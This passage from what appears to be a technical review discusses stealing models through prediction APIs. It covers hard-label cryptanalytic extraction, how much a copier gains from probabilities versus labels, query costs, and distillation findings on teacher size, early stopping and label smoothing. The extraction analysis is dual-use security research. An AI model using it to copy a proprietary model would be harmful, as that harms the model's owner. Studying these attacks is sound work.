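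The claim of polynomial growth also depends on every hidden unit switching on and off often enough for the copier to notice. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) found that this condition becomes less realistic in deeper networks. Some units stay on for almost every input, and the number of queries needed to see one switch off can grow exponentially with depth. Skipping such a unit spoils the recovery of later layers, because its output still feeds into them. The paper's solution is to infer the missing weights from bends caused by units in the next layer.

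In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the same researchers then carried out what they describe as the first complete recovery of trained deep networks from labels alone. They found the signs without further queries by comparing the directions of the boundary on either side of each bend. The four targets classified MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing and had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each. The copies matched the targets' labels on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs.

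Those test inputs were random noise, not pictures. The copier had failed to recover units that were active on at most 1% of noise inputs. If pictures activate some of these units more often, fidelity on pictures could be lower.

The attack needed about 5.3 billion labels to copy each network with four hidden layers, or nearly 400,000 for each of the network's roughly 13,500 parameters. Networks with six hidden layers took about 106 billion labels each. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction in 2016. At that price, copying one of the smaller networks would cost about $530,000. The attack also assumes that the target is a fully connected network of known size and accepts inputs of any value at high precision, which an image service normally wouldn't.

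Partly recovered parameters may be of limited use for copying more demanding targets. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their copier access to gradients, hidden activations and some of the target's weights, then finished the copies by training on labels. On two CIFAR-10 targets, the copies reached 56.4% and 58.3% fidelity. They beat the paper's ordinary distillation baseline but were far from exact, even with this privileged access. Training on answers therefore remains the practical way to copy a large classifier.

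### A target trained on a billion images

Jagielski and colleagues tried this on an image classifier that had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. It had 193 million parameters and was 84.2% accurate on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The copier had ImageNet's training photographs but treated them as unlabelled, and trained two sizes of ResNet on the target's probabilities. The alternative was to train the same networks on ImageNet's true labels. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of test images for which the true class is among the copy's five most likely answers:

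| Copy | Training images | True labels | All the target's probabilities | Target's top five probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 130,000 | 81.86% | 82.71% | 82.97% |
| ResNet-200 | 130,000 | 83.50% | 84.81% | 85.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 92.45% | 93.00% | 93.12% |
| ResNet-200 | 1.3 million | 93.70% | 94.26% | 94.21% |

Copies trained on the target's probabilities did better than copies trained on the true labels in every row, by 0.55 to 1.31 points. The advantage was smaller with more images, and the top five probabilities worked as well as all thousand. Fidelity rose more than accuracy in all four rows. For the larger copy with all the images, fidelity rose by 1.13 points and accuracy by 0.56. This makes sense because true labels contain no information about the target's mistakes.

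No copy in this experiment trained on the target's hard labels, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from the extra numbers in each answer. Some of it may have come from the target's top labels. For example, a photograph of a desk and a lamp has only one true label in ImageNet, and the target might predict the more prominent object.

Better use of unlabelled images had a larger effect than any of these differences. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, the copier could query the target on only 250 images but had the rest of the training set without labels. A copy trained only on the 250 answers was 53.35% accurate. MixMatch, a method that also trains on the copy's own guesses for unlabelled images, raised this to 87.98%. With 4,000 queries, accuracy was 86.51% without MixMatch and 93.29% with it. The target was 95.75% accurate. A copier with few queries but plenty of suitable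 images can therefore also compensate for uninformative answers by training on those images without labels.

### When true labels do just as well

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked what a copier gains from a target that it couldn't get by paying people to label the same data. One target was a ResNet-34 with 95.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another was BERT, a language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 83.64% accurate on MNLI, a collection of such sentence pairs.

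Shafran and colleagues trained copies on a random share of each target's training inputs, using the target's probabilities, its labels, or the true labels. All three gave nearly the same accuracy. With 30% of the training data, the copies also learned at about the same speed. The amount of data affected accuracy much more. On CIFAR-10, copies trained on the target's probabilities reached 79.21% accuracy with a tenth of the data and 92.09% with half. The three kinds of label also gave similar results on Indoor-67, Caltech-256 and CUBS-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

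Shafran and colleagues conclude that such a target acts mainly as a labelling service, and not always the cheapest one. But their choice of queries made a tie likely, because the targets had already trained on these inputs with the true labels and so probably returned almost the same labels, with probabilities close to 1. Liu and colleagues suspected the same problem when they found that a target's own training images were poor queries. Shafran and colleagues suggest that new images from the same source might work equally well, but they don't test this.

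They also measured only accuracy. For reconnaissance, copies trained on true labels would be a poor substitute.

### Where probabilities made a large difference

In another experiment, Shafran and colleagues gave the copier a small share of the target's training images and filled the rest of the budget with other inputs. The total always equalled the size of the original training set, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10. These are the copies' accuracies:

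| Queries | Labels | Probabilities | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% training images, 99% random pixels | 26.43% | 47.24% | 20.8 |
| 1% training images, 99% photographs of house numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% | 7.2 |
| 10% training images, 90% random pixels | 81.31% | 82.56% | 1.25 |

Probabilities helped most when the copier had few training images and its other queries looked least like them. Using more suitable images helped more than using probabilities. In the first row, switching from labels to probabilities gained 20.8 points, while replacing 4,500 of the random images with training photographs gained 54.9 points with labels alone.

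The target was rarely so certain about random images that its probabilities were indistinguishable from a label, which helps explain why the probabilities were valuable for noise. It gave more than 90% to one class for 59% of these images, but for almost none of them at a temperature of 2, which halves the logits.

On MNLI, Shafran and colleagues found less benefit from probabilities, even with queries made of random words. They attribute this to the many common words that nonsense and real sentences share. Another possible explanation is that MNLI has only three classes, so each answer contains two independent numbers, compared with nine for CIFAR-10. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

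### Reconciling the results

Other researchers report a more consistent advantage for probabilities. Every paper in the review by Oliynyk and colleagues that compared probabilities with labels found that probabilities gave better copies. *Knockoff Nets* is one of the papers usually cited for this. Its copier sent general ImageNet photographs to classifiers of birds, indoor scenes and everyday objects. Shafran and colleagues copied the same classifiers but compared labels with probabilities only on the classifiers' own training images, so their result doesn't contradict the one in *Knockoff Nets*.

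When the bird classifier receives one of its training photographs of a song sparrow, the label "song sparrow" is correct and provides nearly all the information that the probabilities would. No label is correct for a photograph of a teapot, and the probabilities of all 200 species reveal much more than "song sparrow" alone. The same can be true when the query is noise.

Probabilities are also more useful than labels in data-free attacks. Truong and colleagues trained an image generator to produce queries on which the copy and target disagree. To improve the generator, the copier has to know how a small change in an image affects the target's answer. Almost any change shifts the probabilities slightly, but the label stays the same until the image crosses a decision boundary. Data-free copying is still possible with only labels, as Yuan and colleagues showed by using the copy's own probabilities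 to guide their generator.

Extra classes seem to increase the advantage of probabilities over labels only when the target spreads its probability among several of them. A probability output for a thousand classes contains 999 independent numbers, but Jagielski and colleagues needed only the top five. Labels also become more informative as classes are added, carrying up to 10 bits each with a thousand classes but at most 1 bit with two. On the targets with 67 to 256 classes, probabilities gave little advantage when the queries were the target's own training images.

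A larger query budget usually shrinks the advantage of probabilities over labels, because more labels can make up for the missing probabilities. For the simple models that Tramèr and colleagues solved exactly, replacing each answer that included probabilities took 50 to 100 labels. Probabilities gave a much smaller advantage for the ImageNet copies, where even the true labels did almost as well.

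Whether a copier can afford to make up the difference depends on the price of each answer. Labelling CIFAR-10's 60,000 images through Amazon would cost about $2,400, according to Shafran and colleagues, so a data-free attack with 20 million queries is cheaper only if each answer costs less than $0.00012. The attack would have cost $2,000 at Amazon's 2016 price for predictions and $10,000 at Google's minimum price of $0.50 per thousand. A copier who already had 3,000 of the training images could pay up to 80 cents per answer before hand-labelling the whole dataset became cheaper. But the copy would be much weaker, since even 6,000 images gave only about 79% accuracy.

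## Larger and more accurate image teachers

Two papers from 2019 found that when a small image classifier is distilled from a larger one, a teacher of moderate size and accuracy can produce a better student than the most accurate teacher, which is often also the largest. This can happen even when the student sees every probability the teacher outputs. Researchers call this finding the capacity gap because they first attributed it to the student's lack of capacity to imitate a much larger network. Later experiments give reasons to doubt that explanation.

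### Where the student's accuracy turns down

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, taught the same small student with a series of wider and wider teachers on CIFAR-10. All the networks were WideResNets, a type of ResNet whose name gives its depth and width, so WRN-16-8 has 16 layers and is eight times as wide as WRN-16-1. The student was a WRN-16-1 with 170,000 parameters. It learned from the true labels and from the teacher's probabilities at temperature 4. The accuracies are averages over five runs:

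| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 91.25% | – |
| WRN-16-1 | 0.17 million | 91.25% | 91.82% | – |
| WRN-16-2 | 0.69 million | 93.73% | 92.39% | – |
| WRN-16-3 | 1.55 million | 94.66% | 92.32% | 93.68% |
| WRN-16-4 | 2.74 million | 95.04% | 92.27% | 93.48% |
| WRN-16-6 | 6.17 million | 95.47% | 92.07% | 93.09% |
| WRN-16-8 | 10.96 million | 95.59% | 91.97% | 92.99% |

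The student did best with WRN-16-2 or WRN-16-3 as its teacher, and the difference between those two results was smaller than the variation between runs. The largest teacher was 1.86 points more accurate than WRN-16-2, but the student scored 0.42 points lower with it. This student still did better with the largest teacher than with none, but a deeper student, WRN-28-1, did not. The deeper student scored 92.90% without a teacher, 93.05% with its best teacher and 92.77% with its largest, which had about 65 times as many parameters as the student.

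Fidelity also fell, whereas it rose with the target's accuracy for Oliynyk and colleagues' pre-trained copies. The WideResNet students were small and were not pre-trained, which supports the earlier suggestion that a more accurate target helps only a copier with a strong enough model.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 student became less accurate as its teacher got larger. It scored 69.76% without a teacher, 69.43% with another ResNet-18, 69.21% with a ResNet-34 and 69.05% with a ResNet-50, even though the teachers' accuracy rose from 69.76% to 76.15%. Cho and Hariharan noticed that the teacher's probabilities helped early in training and hurt later. When they dropped the distillation loss before the end and finished training on true labels, every student beat the one without a teacher. Larger teachers still produced less accurate students, with accuracy falling from 70.99% for the ResNet-18 teacher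 to 70.55% for a ResNet-152.

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, found a similar turning point with plainer networks. Their student had two convolutional layers, and its teachers had four, six, eight or ten. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, larger teachers were more accurate, but the student's accuracy rose and then fell as teacher size increased. They suggest that a larger teacher gives better answers but is harder to imitate and produces probabilities closer to hard labels, and that the student's accuracy falls once these two disadvantages outweigh the advantage.

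### Separating size from accuracy

In these experiments the larger teachers were also the more accurate ones. Zong, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Better Teacher Better Student*, tried to vary the two separately on ImageNet. They trained four versions of ResNet-34 to different accuracies, then compared the third version with larger ResNets of similar accuracy. The student was always a ResNet-18, which scored 69.55% without a teacher. The table gives the teachers' top-5 accuracy and the students' ordinary accuracy:

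| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's top-5 accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, version 1 | 21.8 million | 91.42% | 70.68% |
| ResNet-34, version 2 | 21.8 million | 91.90% | 71.36% |
| ResNet-34, version 3 | 21.8 million | 92.70% | 71.60% |
| ResNet-34, version 4 | 21.8 million | 92.96% | 71.41% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 92.88% | 71.63% |
| ResNet-101 | 44.6 million | 92.73% | 71.32% |
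| ResNet-152 | 60.2 million | 92.80% | 71.21% |

More accurate teachers generally produced better students when the architecture was fixed, although the fourth version produced a slightly worse student than the third. The two largest teachers produced the worst students when accuracy was nearly fixed. Zong and colleagues conclude that students benefit from a more accurate teacher but do worse with a larger one.

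The effect of size is only 0.39 points between ResNet-34 and ResNet-152, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Matching the teachers' accuracy also meant training them unequally well. The third ResNet-34 had learned from another teacher and was better than an ordinary ResNet-34, while the ResNet-152 was worse than the one Cho and Hariharan used, whose top-5 accuracy was 93.97%. The better student may therefore have done better because of how its teacher was trained.

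The supplementary results of Cho and Hariharan allow another comparison at nearly constant accuracy. All four of these teachers taught the WRN-16-1 student on CIFAR-10:

| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40-24 | 0.69 million | 94.58% | 91.65% |
| WRN-16-3 | 1.55 million | 94.66% | 92.32% |
| WRN-250-1 | 3.97 million | 94.73% | 91.21% |
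| WRN-16-8, trained for 65 epochs instead of 200 | 10.96 million | 94.73% | 92.52% |

Here the largest teacher produced the best student. The worst student came from a teacher with 250 layers, and the second worst from a DenseNet, which connects its layers differently from a WideResNet. Both teachers were smaller than the WRN-16-8. A teacher's depth, architecture and training length can evidently matter more than its number of parameters.

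### Whether the student can fit the teacher

Cho and Hariharan argue that a small student cannot represent a solution similar to a large teacher's. If that were the whole explanation, the student should fit large teachers badly even on its training images. On CIFAR-10, the WRN-16-1 student disagreed with the WRN-16-3 teacher on 1.70% of training images and with the larger WRN-16-8 on 1.69%. Disagreement grew only on test images, from 6.32% to 7.01%. But comparing labels is a weak test of fit, because large teachers label nearly all their training images correctly and the comparison ignores the probabilities they give to other classes.

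The distillation loss does account for those probabilities, but its results on ImageNet are mixed. When the researchers stopped distillation early, the final loss on training images rose with teacher size, from 2.23 for ResNet-18 to 2.36 for ResNet-34 and 2.66 for ResNet-50. When they continued to the end, the losses were 2.92, 1.36 and 1.55, in the same order, so the hardest teacher to fit was apparently the one with the student's own architecture. The pattern was more regular in *Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Distillation* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2020), where the accuracy of a ResNet-14 student fell once the teacher was larger than a ResNet-32, and the distillation loss kept rising with teacher size.

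Even a steady rise in the loss wouldn't prove that the student lacks capacity, since training may fail to find a good solution. Zong and colleagues obtained much better ResNet-18 students by replacing random patches of the student's internal features with the teacher's during training, and replacing more of them when the two networks' features differed more. With five EfficientNet teachers of increasing size, the student's accuracy rose at every step, from 72.46% to 74.05%. A ResNet-18 can therefore represent a better classifier than those produced by ordinary distillation from large ResNets. However, an extractor couldn't use this method because it requires the teacher's internal activations.

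### Students that could match their teachers but don't

Stanton and colleagues gave the student and teacher the same architecture to remove the difference in capacity. A small LeNet student trained on enough images of handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test digits. But a ResNet-20 student on CIFAR-100 agreed with its ResNet-20 teacher on only 78.95% of the images it was trained on after 300 epochs, and on 83.3% after 5,000.

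The student could have matched the teacher perfectly by having the same parameters. To see why training didn't find this solution, the researchers started students at different points between random parameters and the teacher's final ones. A student that started a quarter of the way to the teacher's parameters still ended with poor agreement, but one that started three eighths of the way there reached nearly 100%. Fidelity on test images was about 77% whether or not the student started from the parameters that the teacher had before its training. Shared starting parameters had mattered greatly in the subliminal learning experiments, but those experiments tested outputs that the student had not been trained to match.

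The student's capacity seems to have had little effect on how well it matched the teacher, even when the teacher was larger. Doubling the student's depth improved test agreement by only two or three points. Stanton and colleagues also used ensembles as teachers, averaging the probabilities of up to 12 ResNet-56 networks. Larger ensembles were more accurate and easier to match, perhaps because averaging smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes. This is the reverse of the usual capacity gap. The student's accuracy stopped improving once the ensemble had about four networks, but it didn't fall.

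Matching a teacher more closely doesn't always make a student more accurate. When a single ResNet-56 taught another, adding synthetic images raised the student's fidelity but lowered its accuracy. The student had been more accurate than its teacher, and it lost that advantage as its answers became more like the teacher's. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, the same extra images slightly raised the student's accuracy, because the ensemble was more accurate than the student.

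The choice of real images involves a similar trade-off between accuracy and fidelity. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images in half and trained teacher ensembles on the first half. Students that learned from the teachers' outputs on those images were more accurate, but had lower fidelity, than students that learned from the teachers' outputs on the other half. Liu and colleagues had also found lower fidelity when they queried targets with the targets' own training images. A target's training images can therefore be better queries for theft, while new images are better for reconnaissance.

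*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a closer link between fidelity and accuracy when it varied the amount of training data. In students with the same architecture as their teachers, higher fidelity was associated with a larger gain from distillation, especially on small datasets. Fidelity never reached 100% in these experiments either.

### Overconfident teachers

After a large network has classified every training image correctly, it can keep reducing its training loss by making its logits larger, which moves the probability of the right class closer to 1. Guo and colleagues argue that small students have trouble producing such large logits, and that training them to do so interferes with learning how the classes relate to one another.

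The earlier photograph of a dog shows how much this can matter. Suppose the teacher's logits for dog, cat and car are 12, 4 and 0, and the student's are 6, 2 and 0. The student ranks the classes correctly, and its dog and cat logits are in the right ratio. But at temperature 4, including the usual factor of 16, its KL divergence from the teacher is 1.88, about ten times the 0.19 for the earlier student, which gave cat and car the same probability. Training would therefore mostly push the student to become more confident.

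Spherical distillation, the method Guo and colleagues propose, removes this pressure by giving all logit vectors the same length. Each vector $z$ becomes

$$\tilde z=\bar\ell\,\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

where $\lVert z\rVert$ is its length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the teacher's logit vectors. The rescaling keeps the order of the classes and the ratios between their logits. The vectors (12, 4, 0) and (6, 2, 0) become identical, so the student in the example would have nothing left to learn from this image. A copier who receives precise probabilities could do the same after recovering the logits, as Truong and colleagues did. A loss based only on the ranking of the classes would discard even more, since it would ignore the ratios too.

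Guo and colleagues tested the idea on five pairs of networks on CIFAR-100. In four of the pairs, students trained only on the true labels and the length of the teacher's logit vectors did worse than students trained without a teacher. Compared with ordinary distillation, rescaling the teacher's logits raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points, and rescaling both the teacher's and the student's raised it by 0.8 to 2.2 points. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 student reached 73.0% with a ResNet-50 teacher. The results on the five pairs show that matching the teacher's confidence is generally unhelpful, but because each pair had a different student, they don't show that it causes the turning point.

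Overconfidence may partly explain why larger teachers produced worse students, although Cho and Hariharan rejected that explanation because a higher temperature didn't help. At temperature 20, their ResNet-18 student still scored 69.25% with a ResNet-18 teacher, 69.02% with a ResNet-50 and 68.73% with a ResNet-152. But when they stopped distillation early at that temperature, the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 teachers both produced students that scored 71.00%. At temperature 4, the ResNet-50's student had been 0.34 points worse. Temperature is also a weaker correction than rescaling, because it divides the logits for every image by the same number and so leaves the most confident answers more confident than the rest.

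### Teachers that stop training early

If size itself made large teachers harder to learn from, training them for less time wouldn't help. Cho and Hariharan shortened the training of WRN-16-8, lowering its learning rate on a correspondingly faster schedule, and then used it to teach WRN-16-1:

| Teacher's training | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 35 epochs | 93.76% | 92.22% |
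| 50 epochs | 94.50% | 92.40% |
| 65 epochs | 94.73% | 92.52% |
| 80 epochs | 95.02% | 92.36% |
| 200 epochs | 95.59% | 91.97% |

The teacher trained for 65 epochs was 0.86 points less accurate than the one trained for 200, but its student was 0.55 points more accurate. When teachers with widths of 3, 4, 6 and 8 were trained for 65 epochs, their students' accuracies were within 0.13 points of one another, so the wider teachers were no longer at a disadvantage. That disadvantage must come from something that develops late in a large teacher's training.

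*Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019) found a similar optimum on CIFAR-100. Of five WideResNet teachers trained for 40 to 200 epochs, the one trained for 80 produced the best five-layer student, even though the longer-trained teachers hadn't overfitted. The benefit of shorter training was smaller on ImageNet. It improved the students of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 teachers by 0.14 to 0.30 points, and the ResNet-152 still produced the worst student.

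A teacher's training can also end too soon. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained six-layer teachers for 5, 10, 15 and 100 epochs and found that the more accurate teachers produced better students. This is compatible with the table, in which 35 epochs were too few, because the best length could be anywhere above 15 epochs.

Early stopping could make a teacher better for its student by leaving it less confident or by leaving it with a simpler function to teach. *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (2020) argues for the second explanation, on the grounds that networks learn the broad features of a function before its details. But it also shows that the teacher's logits grow during training. Rescaling the logits of early-stopped and fully trained teachers to the same length would help separate the two explanations, because any remaining advantage for the early-stopped teachers couldn't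 come from the size of their logits.

### Intermediate teachers

Another remedy is to distil in stages. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a medium-sized "teacher assistant" on the large teacher's answers, then trained the student on the assistant's answers. Their two-layer student scored 70.16% on CIFAR-10 without a teacher, 72.57% with a ten-layer teacher and 73.51% with a four-layer assistant in between. On ImageNet, a ResNet-20 assistant between a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-14 raised the student's accuracy from 66.60% to 67.36%.

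Other gains were smaller, and assistants didn't always help. On CIFAR-100, a four-layer assistant raised the two-layer student's accuracy from 44.57% to 44.92%, but a six-layer one made no difference and an eight-layer one lowered it to 44.28%. The paper reports the best test accuracy from 120 trials of each configuration, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Cho and Hariharan found no benefit from the same approach. Distilling WRN-16-8 into WRN-16-3 and then into WRN-16-1 gave a student with 92.01% accuracy, compared with 91.97% when WRN-16-8 taught WRN-16-1 directly. A WRN-16-3 trained only on true labels gave a better student, at 92.32%, although it was less accurate than the distilled WRN-16-3 (94.66% against 95.20%). The two WRN-16-3 networks had the same size and architecture, so learning from the large teacher may have made the distilled one a worse teacher. The difference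 between their students is only slightly larger than the typical variation between runs, but it is in the same direction as the results with early-stopped teachers.

### Longer training

Students may also do badly with large teachers because researchers stop training them too soon. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, trained a ResNet-50 student for up to 9,600 epochs on ImageNet. Its teacher was a ResNet-152 of twice the usual width, with 83.0% accuracy and about ten times the student's computing cost. They cropped each image at random, blended pairs of images together, and gave the student and teacher exactly the same result. The table compares this method with training on true labels and with a cheaper form of distillation that stores the teacher's answer to each original image and reuses it:

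| Epochs | True labels | Stored answers | New answers to altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 76.59% | 76.45% | 78.00% |
| 300 | 78.08% | 77.76% | 80.30% |
| 1,200 | 78.15% | 78.11% | 81.54% |
| 4,800 | 76.59% | 77.56% | 82.18% |
| 9,600 | – | 76.95% | 82.31% |

The student kept improving with new answers and came within 0.7 points of its teacher, but extra training with stored answers eventually made it worse. After long training, the student matched its teacher on two smaller datasets, of pets and of scenes, and did better than the teacher on photographs of food. When a student trails its teacher after 90 epochs, the cause can therefore be mostly too little training and too little variety in the queries, even if the student seems to lack capacity.

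A more accurate teacher also gave a better student. Beyer and colleagues adapted the same teacher to higher-resolution images, which raised its accuracy to 83.7%. Its student was better at all four training lengths, reaching 82.64% after 9,600 epochs. This agrees with the general pattern that Zong and colleagues found at fixed architecture. But it doesn't test the capacity gap, because the teacher's size didn't change. Testing the gap would require training the same student for thousands of epochs with both moderate and large teachers. The results of Stanton and colleagues suggest that longer training alone may not produce a close match, since increasing it from 1,000 to 5,000 epochs raised agreement on training images by only about two points.

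An extractor could rarely afford to train a student for this long. Every altered image needs a new answer from the target, so 9,600 epochs on 1.26 million images require about 12 billion queries, which would cost $1.2 million at Amazon's 2016 price. An extractor who can pay for only one answer per image has to reuse stored answers, and in the stored-answer column no student did better than the best one trained on true labels. Long training doesn't bring the same benefit to language models, according to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which found that with enough text, a student with even a well-chosen teacher does no better than one trained in the ordinary way.

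## Label-smoothed teachers and the value of true probabilities

Label smoothing changes the labels a teacher trains on but not the teacher's size or architecture. It often makes the teacher slightly more accurate. However, in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found that it can also make the teacher's student less accurate, even though the student sees all the teacher's probabilities.

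Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the probability in a hard label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. If $y_k$ is the hard label's probability for class $k$, the smoothed label is

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}}=(1-\alpha)\,y_k+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and the classes dog, cat and car, smoothing changes the label for a photograph of a dog from 1, 0 and 0 to 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. This discourages the teacher from becoming overconfident, but also trains it to give cat and car the same probability. The classifier in the earlier dog example gave cat about seven times the probability of car, and a higher temperature made that ratio easier to learn from. If a teacher learned its smoothed labels exactly, the ratio would be 1, and no temperature could recover the lost information.

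### Better teachers with worse students

Müller and colleagues first noticed the problem with the handwritten digits of MNIST:

| Teacher's training | Teacher's test error | Student's test error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels and dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| Smoothed labels, no dropout | 0.59% | 0.91% |

On 10,000 test digits, the smoothed teacher made 8 fewer mistakes than the other teacher, but its student made 17 more. Smoothing may not be the only cause, because only the first teacher used dropout, which switches off random units during training.

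A larger experiment on CIFAR-10 used a ResNet-56 teacher and an AlexNet student, with five runs for each setting. The teacher's accuracy rose with smoothing until $\alpha$ reached 0.6. But the students of smoothed teachers did no better than AlexNets trained on smoothed labels without a teacher, and some did worse. The students of the unsmoothed teacher beat those AlexNets at every temperature tested.

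Müller and colleagues explain the result by noting that a network's last layer compares an image's features with a template for each class. Without smoothing, the features of a dog that looks like a cat can be closer to the cat template than those of other dogs, so the logits show the resemblance. Smoothing pushes the features of every dog close to the dog template and to an equal distance from all the other templates. The dogs then form a tight cluster, and the teacher gives nearly the same output for each.

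To measure the loss of information, the researchers took 600 training images of airplanes and dogs and estimated how much information the difference between the two logits gave about which image the network had received. Identifying the exact image would take 9.2 bits. The estimate rose early in training and then slowly fell, especially with label smoothing, towards the one bit that the class label carries.

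### The dispute over temperature

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained ResNet-50 teachers with and without smoothing on ImageNet and on photographs of 200 bird species. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, at temperature 1. These accuracies are averages over three runs:

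| Dataset | Teacher's labels | Teacher | ResNet-18 student | ResNet-50 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Hard | 76.06% | 71.43% | 76.33% |
| | Smoothed | 76.13% | 71.82% | 77.05% |
| Birds | Hard | 79.93% | 77.12% | 80.91% |
| | Smoothed | 81.50% | 78.38% | 82.36% |

Smoothing improved all four students, by much more than the variation between runs. Shen and colleagues accept that smoothing erases information but argue that most of it concerns classes that are easy to tell apart, such as poodles and fish. They also found that smoothing moves the clusters for similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, further apart, which could make those classes easier for a student to learn.

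They conclude that a more accurate teacher generally produces a better student. That could explain the results for birds, where smoothing raised the teacher's accuracy by 1.57 points and its students' by 1.27 and 1.45. But it can't fully explain the ImageNet results, where the teacher gained only 0.07 points and the ResNet-50 student gained 0.73.

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, argue that the earlier papers disagreed because they used different temperatures. They repeated the comparison with $\alpha=0.1$ at several temperatures, again averaging three runs. Their ResNet-50 teachers scored 76.13% without smoothing and 76.20% with it on ImageNet, and 81.58% and 82.07% on birds. The table gives the students' accuracies:

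| Dataset | Student | Teacher's labels | $T=1$ | $T=2$ | $T=3$ | $T=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Hard | 71.55% | 71.35% | 69.57% | 66.23% |
| | | Smoothed | 71.62% | 68.43% | 66.57% | 65.47% |
| | ResNet-50 | Hard | 76.50% | 76.20% | 75.39% | 74.29% |
| | | Smoothed | 77.04% | 76.10% | 75.82% | 74.63% |
| Birds | ResNet-18 | Hard | 80.17% | 80.81% | 80.79% | 73.61% |
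| | | Smoothed | 80.95% | 80.43% | 78.20% | 67.16% |
| | ResNet-50 | Hard | 82.90% | 82.53% | 82.09% | 79.78% |
| | | Smoothed | 83.74% | 83.38% | 82.14% | 77.21% |
| | MobileNet-V2 | Hard | 81.14% | 81.90% | 81.26% | 75.44% |
| | | Smoothed | 81.73% | 80.61% | 78.96% | 70.44% |

At temperature 1, the smoothed teacher produced the better student in all five pairs. At temperature 3, the three smaller students did worse with the smoothed teacher, by 2.3 to 3.0 points, but both ResNet-50 students still did slightly better with it. The harm from smoothing therefore depends on the student as well as the temperature.

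Chandrasegaran and colleagues attribute the harm to the effect of temperature on similar classes. A higher temperature raises the probability of "miniature poodle" for a picture of a standard poodle, which draws the student's features for the two breeds together and undoes the separation that smoothing produced. They measured this effect for ten classes. In the ResNet-18 student, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 reduced the relative distance to similar classes by only 0.4% to 2.8% on training images. It isn't clear that such small changes could lower the student's accuracy by five points.

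The number of classes may matter too. A teacher that had learned ImageNet's smoothed labels exactly would give the right class a probability of 90% at temperature 1, but only 8.7% at temperature 2 and 2.0% at temperature 3. The rest would be spread across the other 999 classes, so at these higher temperatures the student would be trained mostly to match many small, almost equal probabilities.

Temperature can explain Müller and colleagues' MNIST result, because their student matched the teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to using a very high temperature. It can't explain their CIFAR-10 result, because that experiment distilled the smoothed teachers at temperature 1. Those teachers were trained with smoothing of up to 0.75, far more than the 0.1 in Chandrasegaran and colleagues' experiments, and stronger smoothing may erase too much information for any temperature to help.

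An extractor who receives precise probabilities can choose the temperature afterwards. When each teacher was used at its best temperature in the table, the smoothed teacher produced the better student in four of the five pairs, so mild smoothing does little to protect an owner's model from being copied.

### Why true probabilities make good training data

The dispute shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a teacher's answers train a student. In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) propose also judging a teacher by how close its probabilities are to the true ones.

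Some inputs don't determine their class. Suppose 70% of photographs with a certain blurred appearance show dogs and 30% show cats. The true probabilities, or Bayes probabilities, for such a photograph are 0.7 and 0.3. A dataset contains only one label for it, which is effectively a random draw from those probabilities.

Let $p^*_k(x)$ be the Bayes probability of class $k$ for input $x$, and let $\ell_k(f(x))$ be the loss of student $f$ when the right answer is $k$. The student's expected loss on new inputs, called its risk, is

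$$R(f)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_k p^*_k(x)\,\ell_k(f(x))\Big]$$

Nobody can calculate this average over all possible inputs, so training uses an average over $N$ examples. Each example contributes the loss for its labeled class when training uses ordinary labels, and the whole sum in brackets when it uses Bayes probabilities. Both averages equal the true risk in expectation, but the one that uses labels also varies with which label was sampled for each example.

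For example, if a student gives the blurred photograph a 60% chance of being a dog, its loss is 0.51 when the label is "dog" and 0.92 when the label is "cat". The loss is therefore 0.51 in 70% of cases and 0.92 in the rest, averaging 0.63, while with the Bayes probabilities it is 0.63 every time.

Menon and colleagues prove that for any fixed student, training loss computed from Bayes probabilities has no more variance than training loss computed from sampled labels. Some of the variance in the label-based loss comes from which inputs are in the sample, and the rest comes from which labels those inputs received. Using Bayes probabilities removes the second part. The two variances are equal only if the student's loss on each input is the same for every class the input could belong to, as it is when each input has only one possible class.

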